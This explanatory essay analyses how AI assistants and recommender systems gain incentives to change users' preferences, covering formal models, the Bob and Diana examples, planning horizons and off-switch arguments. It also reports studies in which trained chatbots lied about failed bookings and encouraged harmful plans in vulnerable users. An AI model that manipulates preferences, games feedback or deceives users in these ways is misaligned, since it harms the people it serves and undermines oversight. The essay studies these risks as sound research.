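Carroll and colleagues think this proposal could mean two things. On one reading, the new reward function gives each step the value that the person assigns to it at the time. Adding up these values gives the real-time reward, which is the sum above with θₜ in place of θ. This objective is well defined, but it gives no weight to natural Bob's opinion of how the system should treat him once he has changed, and in any interaction longer than two steps it favours turning him into a conspiracy theorist.

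It can even favour a policy that the person opposes in every cognitive state. In another of their examples, doing nothing puts a person in state A and influencing them puts them in state B. In state A the person rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0. In state B the ratings are 25 and 20. Inaction is better by 5 points at every step under either reward function. Suppose the person starts in A and the interaction lasts three steps. Doing nothing throughout earns 5 + 5 + 5 = 15. Influencing the person twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the person spends two of the three steps in state B, where both ratings are higher.

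A defender of real-time reward could reply that the person is better off in state B, and that moving them there is a kindness. This reply depends on whether 25 in state B stands for more well-being than 5 in state A. The person may just give higher numbers when in state B. Carroll and colleagues would have the assistant respect a judgment on which all of the person's reward functions agree. That seems right when the numbers are only ratings. If they were a reliable measure of well-being, it would be harder to defend, since people can be wrong about what is good for them.

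On the other reading, putting θ into the state doesn't settle how to score a step when different values of θ give it different rewards. The designer faces the same choice as in a DR-MDP, but the notation is less convenient because a single reward function makes it awkward to write down what natural Bob thinks of a step at which he is influenced.

Carroll and colleagues also prove that once the designer has chosen a U, the problem always reduces to an ordinary MDP with the same optimal policies. The construction has three steps:

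1. Replace each state with the whole history so far, (s₀, θ₀, a₀, …, sₜ, θₜ).
2. Have the transition function add the newest action, world state and θ to that history.
3. Set the reward to zero until the end, and then pay U(ξ).

The total reward for any trajectory is then exactly U(ξ), so a policy that maximizes one also maximizes the other. However, the set of states becomes much larger. Bob has only two cognitive states, but after t steps there are 2ᵗ possible histories, or about a million after 20 steps. Some objectives require much less than the full history. For real-time reward, adding the current θ to the state is enough.

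The theorem means that changing preferences don't require a new kind of optimization. But the designer must choose U first, and the construction works for any U, whether it uses natural Bob's ratings, uses influenced Bob's ratings, or rewards the system for showing Bob exactly seven videos. Designers face a similar choice in multi-objective MDPs, where they combine several rewards, such as speed and safety, into a single score. In a DR-MDP, the assistant's actions also affect which of the reward functions the person comes to hold.

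### Diana's personal trainer

Carroll and colleagues argue that no general rule can take the transition probabilities and reward functions of any DR-MDP and return the right policy. Their example is Diana, who is lying on the couch, tired, scrolling through bad news on her phone. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energized, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When she is tired, she rates being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100, but when she is energized, she rates being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100. While energized, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired, although she knows she won't want it at the time.

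Diana's DR-MDP is the same as Bob's except for the names, so a rule that uses only the probabilities and the rewards must select the same policy for both. Most people would want the system to leave Bob alone, but some would want the trainer to nudge Diana, because they think she judges her own interests better when she is energized. If both opinions are correct, any such rule gets one of the cases wrong, because the model's structure isn't enough to identify the right policy.

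The opinion about Diana is the less secure of the two, since nudging someone who wants to be left alone may be paternalistic. Carroll and colleagues rate inaction as roughly acceptable in her case and nudging as hard to assess, and they assume opposite verdicts only for the sake of argument. But any pair of cases with the same structure and opposite right answers would be enough for the argument. Someone who would leave Diana on the couch might still favor nudging a stroke patient who resents every physiotherapy session beforehand and is grateful for it afterwards.

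The argument also does not rule out a separate objective for each case. A designer who knows which app is a video feed and which is a personal trainer can easily write one for Bob and another for Diana. This becomes impractical in open-ended settings such as a social media feed, which can affect its users' hobbies, travel plans and political views. Nobody can decide in advance which of all the possible changes the system should encourage.

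One objection is that the two descriptions are incomplete because they omit that conspiracy theories are usually false and exercise is usually healthy. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on such omissions, but they answer that it would be very hard to represent every relevant fact and get people to express its importance as a reward. They add that without a common scale for comparing the ratings of different people, or of one person at different times, even perfectly accurate reward functions could contain the same numbers in both cases.

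The practical part of this answer is not decisive, because designers could add the most important missing facts. Kanwal and Tran propose a model with a separate variable for the person's beliefs about the world. Such a model could record that the videos make Bob's beliefs less accurate, while the workouts don't do this to Diana's. The two cases would then be formally different, but the system would treat them differently only if its objective gave some weight to accurate beliefs, and a designer would have to decide that it should.

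Another reply is that the numbers must be wrong. If becoming a conspiracy theorist would be a disaster for natural Bob, perhaps he should rate the first video far below −100, and lower still for longer interactions, so that no amount of later enjoyment could make up for it. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting. Influenced Bob could respond by raising his own ratings, and natural Bob could lower his again, with no obvious stopping point. The ratings would then reflect each version's attempt to outvote the other more than how much either cared about the videos.

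### One true reward function

A more ambitious reply is that Bob has a single true reward function and both sets of ratings are imperfect evidence of it. Economists have often treated apparent changes of taste similarly. In 1955 Robert Strotz attributed people's failure to carry out their own plans, such as saving for retirement, to how they discount future rewards rather than to any change in their underlying preferences. George Stigler and Gary Becker went further in 1977 and wrote that "no significant behavior has been illuminated by assumptions of differences in tastes". They preferred to explain behaviour by changes in people's incomes and other resources.

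Their position could mean that preferences really are stable, or only that explanations based on stable preferences are simpler. Simplicity may be a good reason to assume stable preferences when predicting what people will buy, but it is a weaker reason when an assistant has to decide whether to change someone. A single formula that correctly predicted how Bob would react in both cognitive states would still contain both reactions. It would do the same thing as putting θ into the state, and the designer would still have to decide how much each reaction should count.

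Carroll and colleagues point out that the kind of true reward function this reply needs would amount to a correct choice of U(ξ), since a reward that can depend on the whole history can represent any U. Assuming that Bob has such a reward function means assuming that there is a right way to weigh his conflicting evaluations. Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is, and they also doubt that anyone could find it.

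One way to look for it would be to correct Bob's feedback for his biases. The usual model of human feedback, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people tend to choose the better option but make random errors. An assistant using it would treat influenced Bob's enthusiasm as good evidence that the videos are valuable to him. The assistant could try to learn his biases and preferences together, but Carroll and colleagues cite work by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that this is impossible in general, because different combinations of biases and preferences can produce the same behaviour.

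The other way would be to get feedback from an idealized Bob, but nobody can idealize Bob in the way that either Roderick Firth or Eliezer Yudkowsky describes. Firth's "ideal observer" would have to know and be able to perceive everything. Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were.

This is a convincing argument that designers can't rely on having a true reward function, but a less convincing one that none exists, because a right answer could exist without anyone being able to find it. An unreachable ideal might also be useful. A designer who can't consult a perfectly informed Bob could still conclude that natural Bob is closer to that ideal than influenced Bob is, and give natural Bob's ratings more authority. This would add a moral judgment to the model, but the designer could give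 reasons for it.

### What the model leaves out

The DR-MDP is simpler than an assistance game. Only the assistant acts, and the transition function already contains all of Bob's reactions. The assistant also has nothing to learn, since it knows which cognitive state Bob is in, how he would rate every step in each state, and how the states change. Carroll and colleagues argue that these assumptions strengthen their conclusion. If it is unclear what an assistant should do even with all this information, the difficulty can't come from uncertainty about Bob's preferences.

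The table compares four models, including two from 2026 that supply some of the missing parts.

| Model | Does the person choose actions? | Does the assistant see θ? | Does θ change? | Can the assistant change θ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRL | Yes | No | No | No |
| DR-MDP | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Online assistance game | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Kanwal and Tran | No | No | Yes | Yes |

In practice, an assistant would have to learn the reward functions and how they change. Carroll and colleagues sketch a method that groups many people by cognitive state, runs reward learning on each group, and estimates the transition probabilities from records of how people changed. This requires people in the same cognitive state to rate everything alike and to change in the same way. It also requires the designer to know each person's cognitive state, which an assistance game treats as hidden.

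A game version would need a transition function that depends on both players' actions, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, aᴴ, aᴿ). If the assistant couldn't see θ, it would also have to include its own effect on the person when it updated its beliefs. The update for drifting preferences would become

b′(θ′) ∝ P(aᴴ | s, b, θ′) × Σ_θ P(θ′ | s, θ, aᴿ) b(θ)

The only addition is that the probability of moving from θ to θ′ now depends on the state and the assistant's action. The assistant can therefore become more certain of what the person wants either by watching or asking them, or by pushing them towards a preference it can predict. Bob is an extreme case, because one video is enough for the system to predict exactly what he wants next. This matters for the off-switch argument, because an assistant that can produce the preferences it predicts has less to gain from asking.

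The first factor in the update, the probability of the person's action, would also be harder to calculate. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that in an assistance game, changes in the assistant's beliefs depend on the person's entire policy as well as on the action it observes. The assistant learns something about Bob's θ from his click on "not interested" only if he would have been less likely to click it with a different θ. If Bob could foresee what the videos would do to him, he might change his policy to protect his present preferences, for example by refusing to click on anything or by deleting the app. The DR-MDP doesn't model such changes of policy. Carroll and colleagues do observe that an AI assistant can commit to a plan more credibly than a person can, but they assume that the person can't switch it off.

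A changing θ also threatens the shared payoff that makes CIRL cooperative. Natural Bob and influenced Bob want different things from the rest of the interaction. The designer could treat Bob as a single player, but would then have to choose a U for him and the assistant to maximize together. If each version of Bob is a separate player who acts on his own ratings, the players' goals conflict and the assistant needs to know whose goals to adopt. Turning the DR-MDP into a game would therefore make it more realistic, but the designer would still have to choose an objective.

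The number of possible values of θ is also a problem. Earlier work on assistance games mostly used about ten or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which presents a method for solving much larger games, uses an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰. A complete table of the probabilities of moving from each value to every other would need about 10⁸⁰⁰ entries for each combination of state and actions. A usable game with changing preferences would need a far more compact description of how they change.

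In the online assistance game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the person is still a player and θ is still hidden. But neither the version with fixed preferences nor the one with an adversary models how a particular action changes a particular person. Each round is also a separate decision, and no world state carries over to the next.

Kanwal and Tran start from the DR-MDP and add to the state. In their model,

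(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

where x is the state of the world and b is now the person's beliefs about it. The system can't observe θ or b directly and has to infer them from what the person does and says. The new variable m is the "interaction structure", meaning the way the system presents information, frames options and asks for input. Designers and institutions set m, while the system's learned policy chooses the action a. For Bob, this separates the effect of an algorithm that picks a conspiracy video from the effect of an app that plays the next video automatically.

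They also divide θ into layers, from passing wants and practical goals to a person's sense of identity and their values. Bob's preferences could then conflict at a single moment, for example if he wanted to watch another video but also saw himself as a sceptic. The DR-MDP can represent his mixed feelings only as one number per step.

The DR-MDP also doesn't let a person directly express a preference about how their preferences change. The reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) takes as inputs the action and the states of the world before and after it, but not the next cognitive state, θ′. Natural Bob's reward of −100 for seeing a video therefore applies whether or not the video changes him. Carroll and colleagues suggest that future models could let reward functions assign value to the change from one reward function to another. Bob could then object to becoming a conspiracy theorist through a recommendation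 algorithm without objecting to every change of mind.

Kanwal and Tran treat such meta-preferences as limits on how the system may change a person. Within those limits, the system tries to maximize R*(τ), the person's true well-being over the whole trajectory τ, though it can only estimate R*. In DR-MDP terms, R* is a choice of U. R* covers both "objective dimensions of human flourishing" and the satisfaction of the person's own preferences, but its definition doesn't specify how to weigh the two when they conflict, or how to combine the satisfaction of natural Bob with that of influenced Bob.

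## Why an assistant gains by steering preferences

Real-time reward scores each step by the preferences the person holds at that step. It is probably the most familiar objective a designer could choose for Bob's app. Carroll and colleagues argue that many recommender systems already maximize something close to it. These systems learn by trial and error to get as many clicks as possible over time, and each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

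An assistant with this objective can get high reward by giving people what they want, or by changing what they want to something that yields more reward. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, gives two reasons why some preferences yield more reward than others. There may be more content to satisfy them, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones.

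### Influence and influence incentives

Let ξ^θ = (θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1}) be the sequence of reward parameters that a person holds over H steps. Each policy π makes some sequences more likely than others, which gives a probability distribution P(ξ^θ | π). Under the inaction policy, π_noop, this distribution is the natural reward evolution. Carroll and colleagues use it to define two terms:

- A policy π influences the person's reward if P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop).
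- An objective creates an influence incentive if P(ξ^θ | π\*) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop) for every policy π\* that is optimal for that objective.

If even one optimal policy doesn't change how a person's reward would naturally evolve, the assistant has no incentive to influence them, because it could earn just as much without doing so. Any change counts as influence, however small, such as raising someone's chance of giving up a diet from 5% to 5.1%.

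Some robotics researchers define influence by what people do. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) calls a robot's policy influential if it earns the robot more reward than its initial policy did and the person responds by acting differently. For example, a self-driving car might merge in front of an aggressive driver, who then starts to drive defensively. The driver may still want the same things as before, in which case the car hasn't influenced the driver's reward. An app that changed Bob's mind but earned less reward by doing so would have influenced his reward without being influential in the robotics sense.

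### Bob's case, step by step

Bob starts out natural, so a system that always shows him a video earns −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, while a system that never does earns 10 at every step. Over n steps the totals are

always a video: −100 + 100(n − 1) = 100n − 200

never a video: 10n

| Steps | Always a video | Never a video |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
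| 4 | 200 | 40 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

The totals are equal at n = 200/90, or about 2.2, so influencing Bob yields more reward from three steps onwards. No mixture of the two policies does better, because waiting a step before the first video replaces a step worth 100 with one worth 10, and stopping after Bob is influenced immediately gives a reward of −100. With three or more steps, every optimal policy therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, so real-time reward creates an influence incentive.

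Whether the system gains by influencing Bob depends on how many steps remain. If Bob were back in his natural state with only one or two steps left, the system would earn more by leaving him alone. Carroll and colleagues write that the best policy shows a video whatever state Bob is in. This is true of the states the policy leads to, but not of his natural state with so few steps left. A table in their appendix also lists the influence as optimal at every horizon, but their main text puts the threshold at the third step, which agrees with the arithmetic.

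A discount factor γ has a similar effect. In an endless interaction, influence yields a higher discounted reward if −100 + 100γ/(1 − γ) > 10/(1 − γ), which holds when γ > 0.55. Designers who want a system to give substantial weight to future rewards usually choose values much closer to 1.

For his objection to prevent the influence over n steps, natural Bob would have to rate the first video at −(90n − 100) or lower, which is −170 for three steps and −8,900 for a hundred. The threshold grows because he objects only once, as natural Bob, while the gain from changing him recurs at every later step.

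### A general result about long horizons

Carroll and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in a broader class of deterministic problems. The person starts in state s₀ with reward parameter θ_A and can switch to only one other, θ_B. The switch is irreversible and happens only if the assistant takes a particular action in a state it can reach.

The theorem compares long-run averages. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step, over an endless interaction, when the assistant follows π and the person starts in state s with parameter θ. Let s′ be the state just after the change. Suppose that for some policy π and some ε above zero,

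r̄(π, s′, θ_B) − max over π_A of r̄(π_A, s₀, θ_A) > ε

where π_A ranges over the policies that never lead the person to hold θ_B. Theorem 1 states that real-time reward then creates an influence incentive whenever the horizon H is long enough. In other words, if the changed person would on average give higher ratings than the unchanged person ever could, an assistant that plans far enough ahead will always do better by changing them.

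Suppose changing the person takes k steps and costs C in total compared with leaving them alone, and afterwards earns g more per step. After n steps, the assistant is ahead by about

g(n − k) − C

C is subtracted only once, but the term in g keeps growing, so the total eventually becomes positive. For Bob, g is 90, k is 1 and C is 110, so the crossover is again at about 2.2 steps.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, because he returns to his natural state whenever the system does nothing. If he could never return, he would meet its conditions, and the crossover would be the same, since the optimal policy never lets him recover. Reversibility matters more when the system must give up reward to keep someone changed. Bob rates the videos that keep him influenced at 100, so the system loses no reward by showing them. If it had to spend half its time on propaganda that he found dull, the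 gain might disappear.

Real people also differ from the theorem's person in that their preferences drift, they respond unpredictably, and they have more than two possible sets of preferences. The proof also gives no general figure for how many steps steering needs to be worthwhile. A change that loses 1,000 points and then earns one extra point per step takes more than 1,000 steps to produce a net gain.

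The gap in the averages also has to be strictly positive. In another example from the paper's appendix, influence gives a reward of 1 at every step, while inaction gives a small fraction of a point at the first step and then alternates between 2 and 0. Both average 1 in the long run, but influence gives the higher total for every odd number of steps and inaction for every even number.

The theorem also doesn't show that the influence is harmful. A patient who comes to enjoy physiotherapy could satisfy its condition, and so could someone who just gives higher ratings after their preferences change.

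### The same incentive in an assistance game

Bob may not be any safer in an assistance game, where he is a player and θ is hidden. Neither CIRL nor the DR-MDP covers such a game with changing preferences, so the following argument is derived from their definitions.

Let θₜ be part of the hidden state, let the person observe it at every step, and let both players receive the real-time reward. The best pair of policies then maximizes

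E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θₜ)]

Now suppose Bob can veto the video at each step without penalty, and a blocked step counts as one without a video. With three steps and no discounting, the players earn 30 if natural Bob blocks every video and 100 if he allows them all. Under the optimal pair of policies, Bob therefore allows the first video even though he rates it at −100. As a perfect team player, he maximizes the shared total, and influenced Bob's ratings apply to two of the three steps. If he judged the whole plan by his present ratings, he would compare −300 with 30 and use the veto.

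This Bob consents only because the model requires it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the optimal pair as the best the two players could do if they coordinated perfectly before the person observed θ. Assuming this coordination is harmless when θ is fixed, because the plan will serve whichever preferences the person turns out to have. But when θ can change, it means Bob agreed to the plan before he had any preferences about conspiracy videos. The convention is still standard, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* also defines a solution as a team strategy that maximizes expected return.

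The off switch has the same weakness. In real-time reward, showing Bob three videos is worth 100 − 30 = 70 more than switching the system off, so a team-player Bob leaves it on. By natural Bob's ratings, the difference is −300 − 30 = −330, so a Bob who acts on his present preferences switches it off. An assistant that expects him to do this also expects to gain 70 by keeping him away from the switch. The off-switch argument fails here because it requires the person's decisions to follow the quantity that the assistant is maximizing, and this Bob's decisions follow his present preferences instead.

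Real users may also go along with a system because they don't look far enough ahead. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models people using an algorithm built to keep them engaged. Short-sighted users give in fully to tempting content and can end up with a lot of regret. Users who look far enough ahead spend a limited number of steps teaching the algorithm what they would rather see. A system that treated all engagement as consent couldn't distinguish a short-sighted user from one who was cooperating willingly.

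Uncertainty about θ doesn't remove the incentive either. Suppose the system is uncertain whether Bob is natural or influenced at the start. Over three steps, always showing a video earns 100 if he is natural and 300 if he is influenced. Never showing one earns 30 and −80, respectively. Always showing a video earns more in both cases, so it is the better of the two policies whatever probability the system assigns to each case.

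If the system is unsure how much natural Bob would mind the first video, which would change his preferences, it may have a reason to ask him. But his answer would affect its plan only if it changed which total is larger. In a three-step interaction, the system would show the video unless he rated it below −170, and in a hundred-step one, unless he rated it below −8,900.

Uncertainty about what a person wants can itself give an assistant a reason to steer their preferences, if changing them is easier than learning them. Suppose Alice loves either Thai or Italian food, and a dinner is worth 1 if it matches her taste and 0 otherwise. The assistant doesn't know which she prefers and gets no feedback, so over n dinners it earns n/2 on average by guessing. If it could give her a lasting love of Thai food by wasting one dinner, it would earn n − 1, which is more whenever n is above 2. The whole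 gain comes from knowing her taste, since Alice is equally easy to please either way. If she could tell the assistant which food she loves, it would earn n and have no reason to change her.

Robots can have a similar reason to influence what people do. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes robots that choose actions to push people into situations where their behaviour reveals more about their goals. The robots do not change the goals themselves.

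### How far ahead the assistant plans

A longer planning horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, because some take many steps. It also allows more time for the gains from influence to make up for its early losses, and it includes more of the long-term harm in the assistant's calculation. An example from Carroll and colleagues shows all three effects. The assistant must commit at the start to influence or inaction. Inaction earns 1 per step. Influence earns −10 at each of the first two steps, after which the person has changed and the reward is 9, falling by one at each later step.

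| Planning horizon | Total from influence | Total from inaction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | −20 | 2 |
| 5 steps | 4 | 5 |
| 6 steps | 10 | 6 |
| 15 steps | 19 | 15 |
| 16 steps | 15 | 16 |

With a horizon of one step, the assistant can't change the person at all. With two to five steps it can, but it doesn't gain by doing so. It does gain with six to fifteen steps, but from sixteen onwards the falling rewards make changing the person a bad choice again. Lengthening the horizon can therefore create the incentive, as when it goes from five steps to ten, or remove it, as when it goes from ten to twenty.

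An assistant's planning horizon is separate from the length of its relationship with a user. An assistant can plan only one step ahead and still talk to the same person every day for ten years. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper about robots that adapt to their users, argues that the risk of manipulation is greatest in long-term interactions because the influence accumulates.

Clickbait shows how such a short-sighted system can influence people. In Carroll and colleagues' version, a misleading headline gets more engagement today but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations. Suppose, for illustration, that a trusting user is worth 3 when shown ordinary news and 4 when shown clickbait, while a disillusioned user is worth 1 when shown ordinary news and 0 when shown clickbait. Suppose also that clickbait always destroys trust and ordinary news restores it.

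A system that plans one step ahead shows a trusting user clickbait, because it yields a reward of 4 and ordinary news yields 3. It then shows the disillusioned user ordinary news, which yields 1 rather than 0. The user trusts it again, and the cycle repeats. The system averages 2.5 per step, but would average 3 if it always showed ordinary news. For a system that plans two steps ahead, clickbait followed by news is worth 5, while news followed by clickbait is worth 7, so it shows news first. It then makes a new two-step plan, which again starts with news, so it never reaches the clickbait planned for the second step. If the interaction had a known last step, the system would show clickbait then.

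A feed has to show something, so this example has no obvious form of inaction. Carroll and colleagues use ordinary news as the baseline, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about how far ahead a system should look. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) argue for myopic systems, which optimize only for the present step. They study algorithms that change the distribution of their own inputs, such as a news recommender that changes its readers' interests or drives some readers away. They argue that such a change can improve only future performance, so a myopic system has no incentive to cause it. YouTube, by contrast, tried longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait, and according to Carroll and colleagues its tests succeeded.

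The two positions are mostly about different things. Unlike Bob's app, a myopic system doesn't change people in order to get later rewards. But it also ignores the later harm its actions cause, such as disillusionment from clickbait. Krueger and colleagues accept that a behaviour can still happen incidentally after the incentive for it is removed.

Their argument also assumes that the reward for a step arrives before the person changes, but a step that lasts an evening may leave plenty of time to change someone's mind first. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a recommender that decides only once which posts to show. The posts affect the user's opinions, which then affect how often the user clicks. Because the clicks come after the change of opinion, the system can gain by making the user more polarized even though it never plans beyond that one decision.

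Since a system can influence people in several ways at once, changing the horizon may also replace one problem with another. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender that stops using clickbait when its designers lengthen the horizon, but then learns to encourage addiction, which yields more reward.

A myopic system, which considers only the next recommendation, can also do much worse than one that plans ahead. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user, who leave after the first recommendation they dislike. One type likes items from category A 95% of the time and items from category B 79% of the time. For the other type, the figures are 10% and 81%. The myopic system always recommends B, which has an 80% chance of pleasing a new user, and users enjoy about 4 items on average before they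 leave. Always recommending A raises the average to 9.55, because the first type stays for 19 items on average, although the second leaves almost at once. The paper proves that the best policy can outperform the myopic one by an arbitrarily large factor.

The far-sighted system in that example does better by driving half its users away, without changing anyone's tastes. Krueger and colleagues would count this as another way for an algorithm to change its own inputs. A designer who gives up the myopic policy to improve performance may therefore get a system that selects its users instead of serving them.

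It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by how much it was expected to increase the user's watch time in that session. Each choice was myopic, but the predicted watch time depended on the rest of the session, including the system's own later recommendations. When engineers repeatedly deploy such a system and retrain it on the results, each round uses the last policy's performance to improve it. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, this process converges on the same policy as explicit long-term planning. They add that real predictions may not be that accurate, that users and content keep changing, and that platforms also filter and reorder what the system picks. They suggest treating the longest period covered by a system's metrics as its effective horizon.

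### Incentives, learned behaviour and intent

An assistant has an influence incentive if the policies that would earn the most reward involve influencing the human's preferences, but training won't necessarily find one of those policies. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if the behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the learning method would tend to find that behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and pursued if the trained system behaves that way.

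In Bob's case, the incentive is present in any interaction of three or more steps. A learner that considers only the current step won't discover it. A learner with a longer horizon could, but it might still fail because its early experiments would yield poor rewards. If it shows natural Bob one video and then stops, it receives −100 twice. It does better than leaving him alone only if it shows him at least three videos in a row, and it may settle on inaction before trying that.

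A learner can also pursue an incentive that its designers meant to hide. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting raises its reward by 1/2 in the current round and lowers it by 1 in the next. A learner that cares only about the current round should therefore always defect, although it would earn more in the long run by always cooperating. Simple learners trained only on the current reward almost always defected.

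The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. Each was still trained only on its current reward, but those that had been cooperating scored higher, so the selection process copied them. A company that tests several versions of an assistant and keeps the one with the most loyal users could have the same effect, even if no version was trained to plan ahead.

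Another method, Q-learning, produced cooperation without any selection, though it too was set to ignore the future. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from past rewards. In three of five runs, it cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time. The learner seldom switched actions, so its estimates came mostly from rounds where it cooperated after cooperating, which earned 0, or defected after defecting, which earned −1/2. It therefore rated cooperation about as highly as defection, though defecting would have earned more in any given round. A system set to consider only its immediate reward may not behave that way.

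To judge whether a system intends to change people, *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses a definition of intent that doesn't depend on what goes on inside the system. An agent intentionally influences something if it does influence it and has an "instrumental control incentive" over it, a term from Everitt and colleagues. Roughly, an agent has this incentive if it can affect the thing and would get a different reward if the thing stayed as it would have been under some other action.

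Suppose the system shows Bob three videos but his preferences somehow stay natural. It then earns −300 instead of 100, so changing Bob is how it earns reward, and by this definition the change is intentional. The one-step clickbait system would still earn 4 for the misleading headline if the user kept trusting it, so the user's disillusionment is a side effect and counts as unintentional.

Carroll and colleagues deliberately include side effects in their own definition of influence incentives. They imagine a system that earns reward only for acting as randomly as possible. Its reward doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, but random behaviour may still change people, and if every optimal policy changes them, the system has an influence incentive. The word "incentive" is a little misleading here, since the system gains nothing from the change, but the broad definition has the advantage of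 covering harm that nobody would call intentional.

Neither definition requires the system to understand what it is doing. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes an instrumental goal as an event that the agent can cause and that increases its reward. The paper leaves open whether an agent needs advanced causal reasoning to pursue one. Bob's app could learn by trial and error to show him videos, without representing his beliefs.

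The paper also distinguishes the reward that an agent observes from the reward its designers intended. An agent tampers with its reward function when it interferes with the conditions meant to keep the two matched. This distinction is hard to apply to Bob if the designers intended to maximize his real-time reward, because changing his preferences changes both rewards together and they still match. The designers would need a standard other than Bob's satisfaction at each moment to call the result a failure.

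## Evidence that AI systems change what people want

A system can have an incentive to steer people's preferences without learning to do it. To show that a trained system steers people, a study would have to find that their preferences changed, and that the system changed them because training rewarded it for doing so. Most studies address only one of these points. Training experiments can trace a system's behaviour to its reward, but they often use simulated users, whose preferences the researchers write. Studies of real people can detect changes in what they choose, but the researchers usually haven't trained the AI to produce those changes. None of the studies below directly tests an assistance game.

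### Training on simulated users' feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. Their main experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. A second language model played the users and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the chatbot to give more replies like those in the first group and fewer like those in the second, then repeated the process with new conversations.

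Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users wanted to book flights or hotels, but the chatbot's booking tool always failed. Users gave low ratings when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In another setting, users described problems such as gambling or drug use and gave high ratings for encouragement. One user, a pharmacist, was thinking of selling medication from her workplace to pay for lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and told her to keep a close eye on the inventory.

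When only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it to those users and treat the others normally. The researchers had described these vulnerable users as gullible, but the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour even faster when the marker was arbitrary, with vulnerable users liking red and the others liking blue. When the two groups had identical opening messages, the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation and made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

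These experiments show that rewarding a model for user approval can teach it to exploit people, but in most of the settings the users' preferences didn't change. The researchers' instructions determined what the simulated user would reward, and the chatbot found replies that earned the reward. Williams and colleagues think it is more natural to say that the chatbot exploits a flaw in people's feedback than that it modifies people's reward functions, although the mathematics allows either description. They call this "feedback gaming" and contrast it with tampering, which they associate with deeper and more lasting effects, such as changes in values.

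The setting most like Bob's involved users who were undecided about something risky, such as playing online bingo despite worrying about gambling. After the chatbot gave its advice, a simulator estimated how likely the user was to go ahead, and a random draw decided whether they did. Users who went ahead enjoyed it and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which led far more users to take the risk and earned it higher ratings later. But the researchers had built in the link between the risky action and the higher ratings, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. A user could also decide to play bingo without any change in preferences.

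The conversations were too short to test the theory's predictions about long horizons. Bob's app can gain by changing him only over three or more steps, and the researchers trained these chatbots on conversations of one or two turns. In exploratory runs with up to ten turns, training was unstable, and harmful behaviour was not significantly more common than with short conversations. The researchers attribute this to a weak training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. That prediction is reasonable, but the experiments don't confirm it.

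Attempts to correct the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests but had little effect on its harmful encouragement, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

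### When the model can't see what each user wants

Williams and colleagues' chatbots could usually pick up clues about which users would reward flattery. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when such clues are weak. The researchers used RLVER, a system for training empathetic chatbots in which the reward is a simulated user's emotional state at the end of a conversation. Of its 500 user profiles, 24.6% describe people who privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong, and the chatbot isn't told which users these are. The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small model, on mixtures in which these reassurance seekers made up 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50% of the users.

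They then tested the models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had judged half of the posters to be at fault. Before training, the model sided with 34% of the at-fault posters without naming any fault of theirs. Training without reassurance seekers left that figure at 34 to 36%. Each 10-point increase in the percentage of reassurance seekers in the training mixture raised it by 3 to 4 points.

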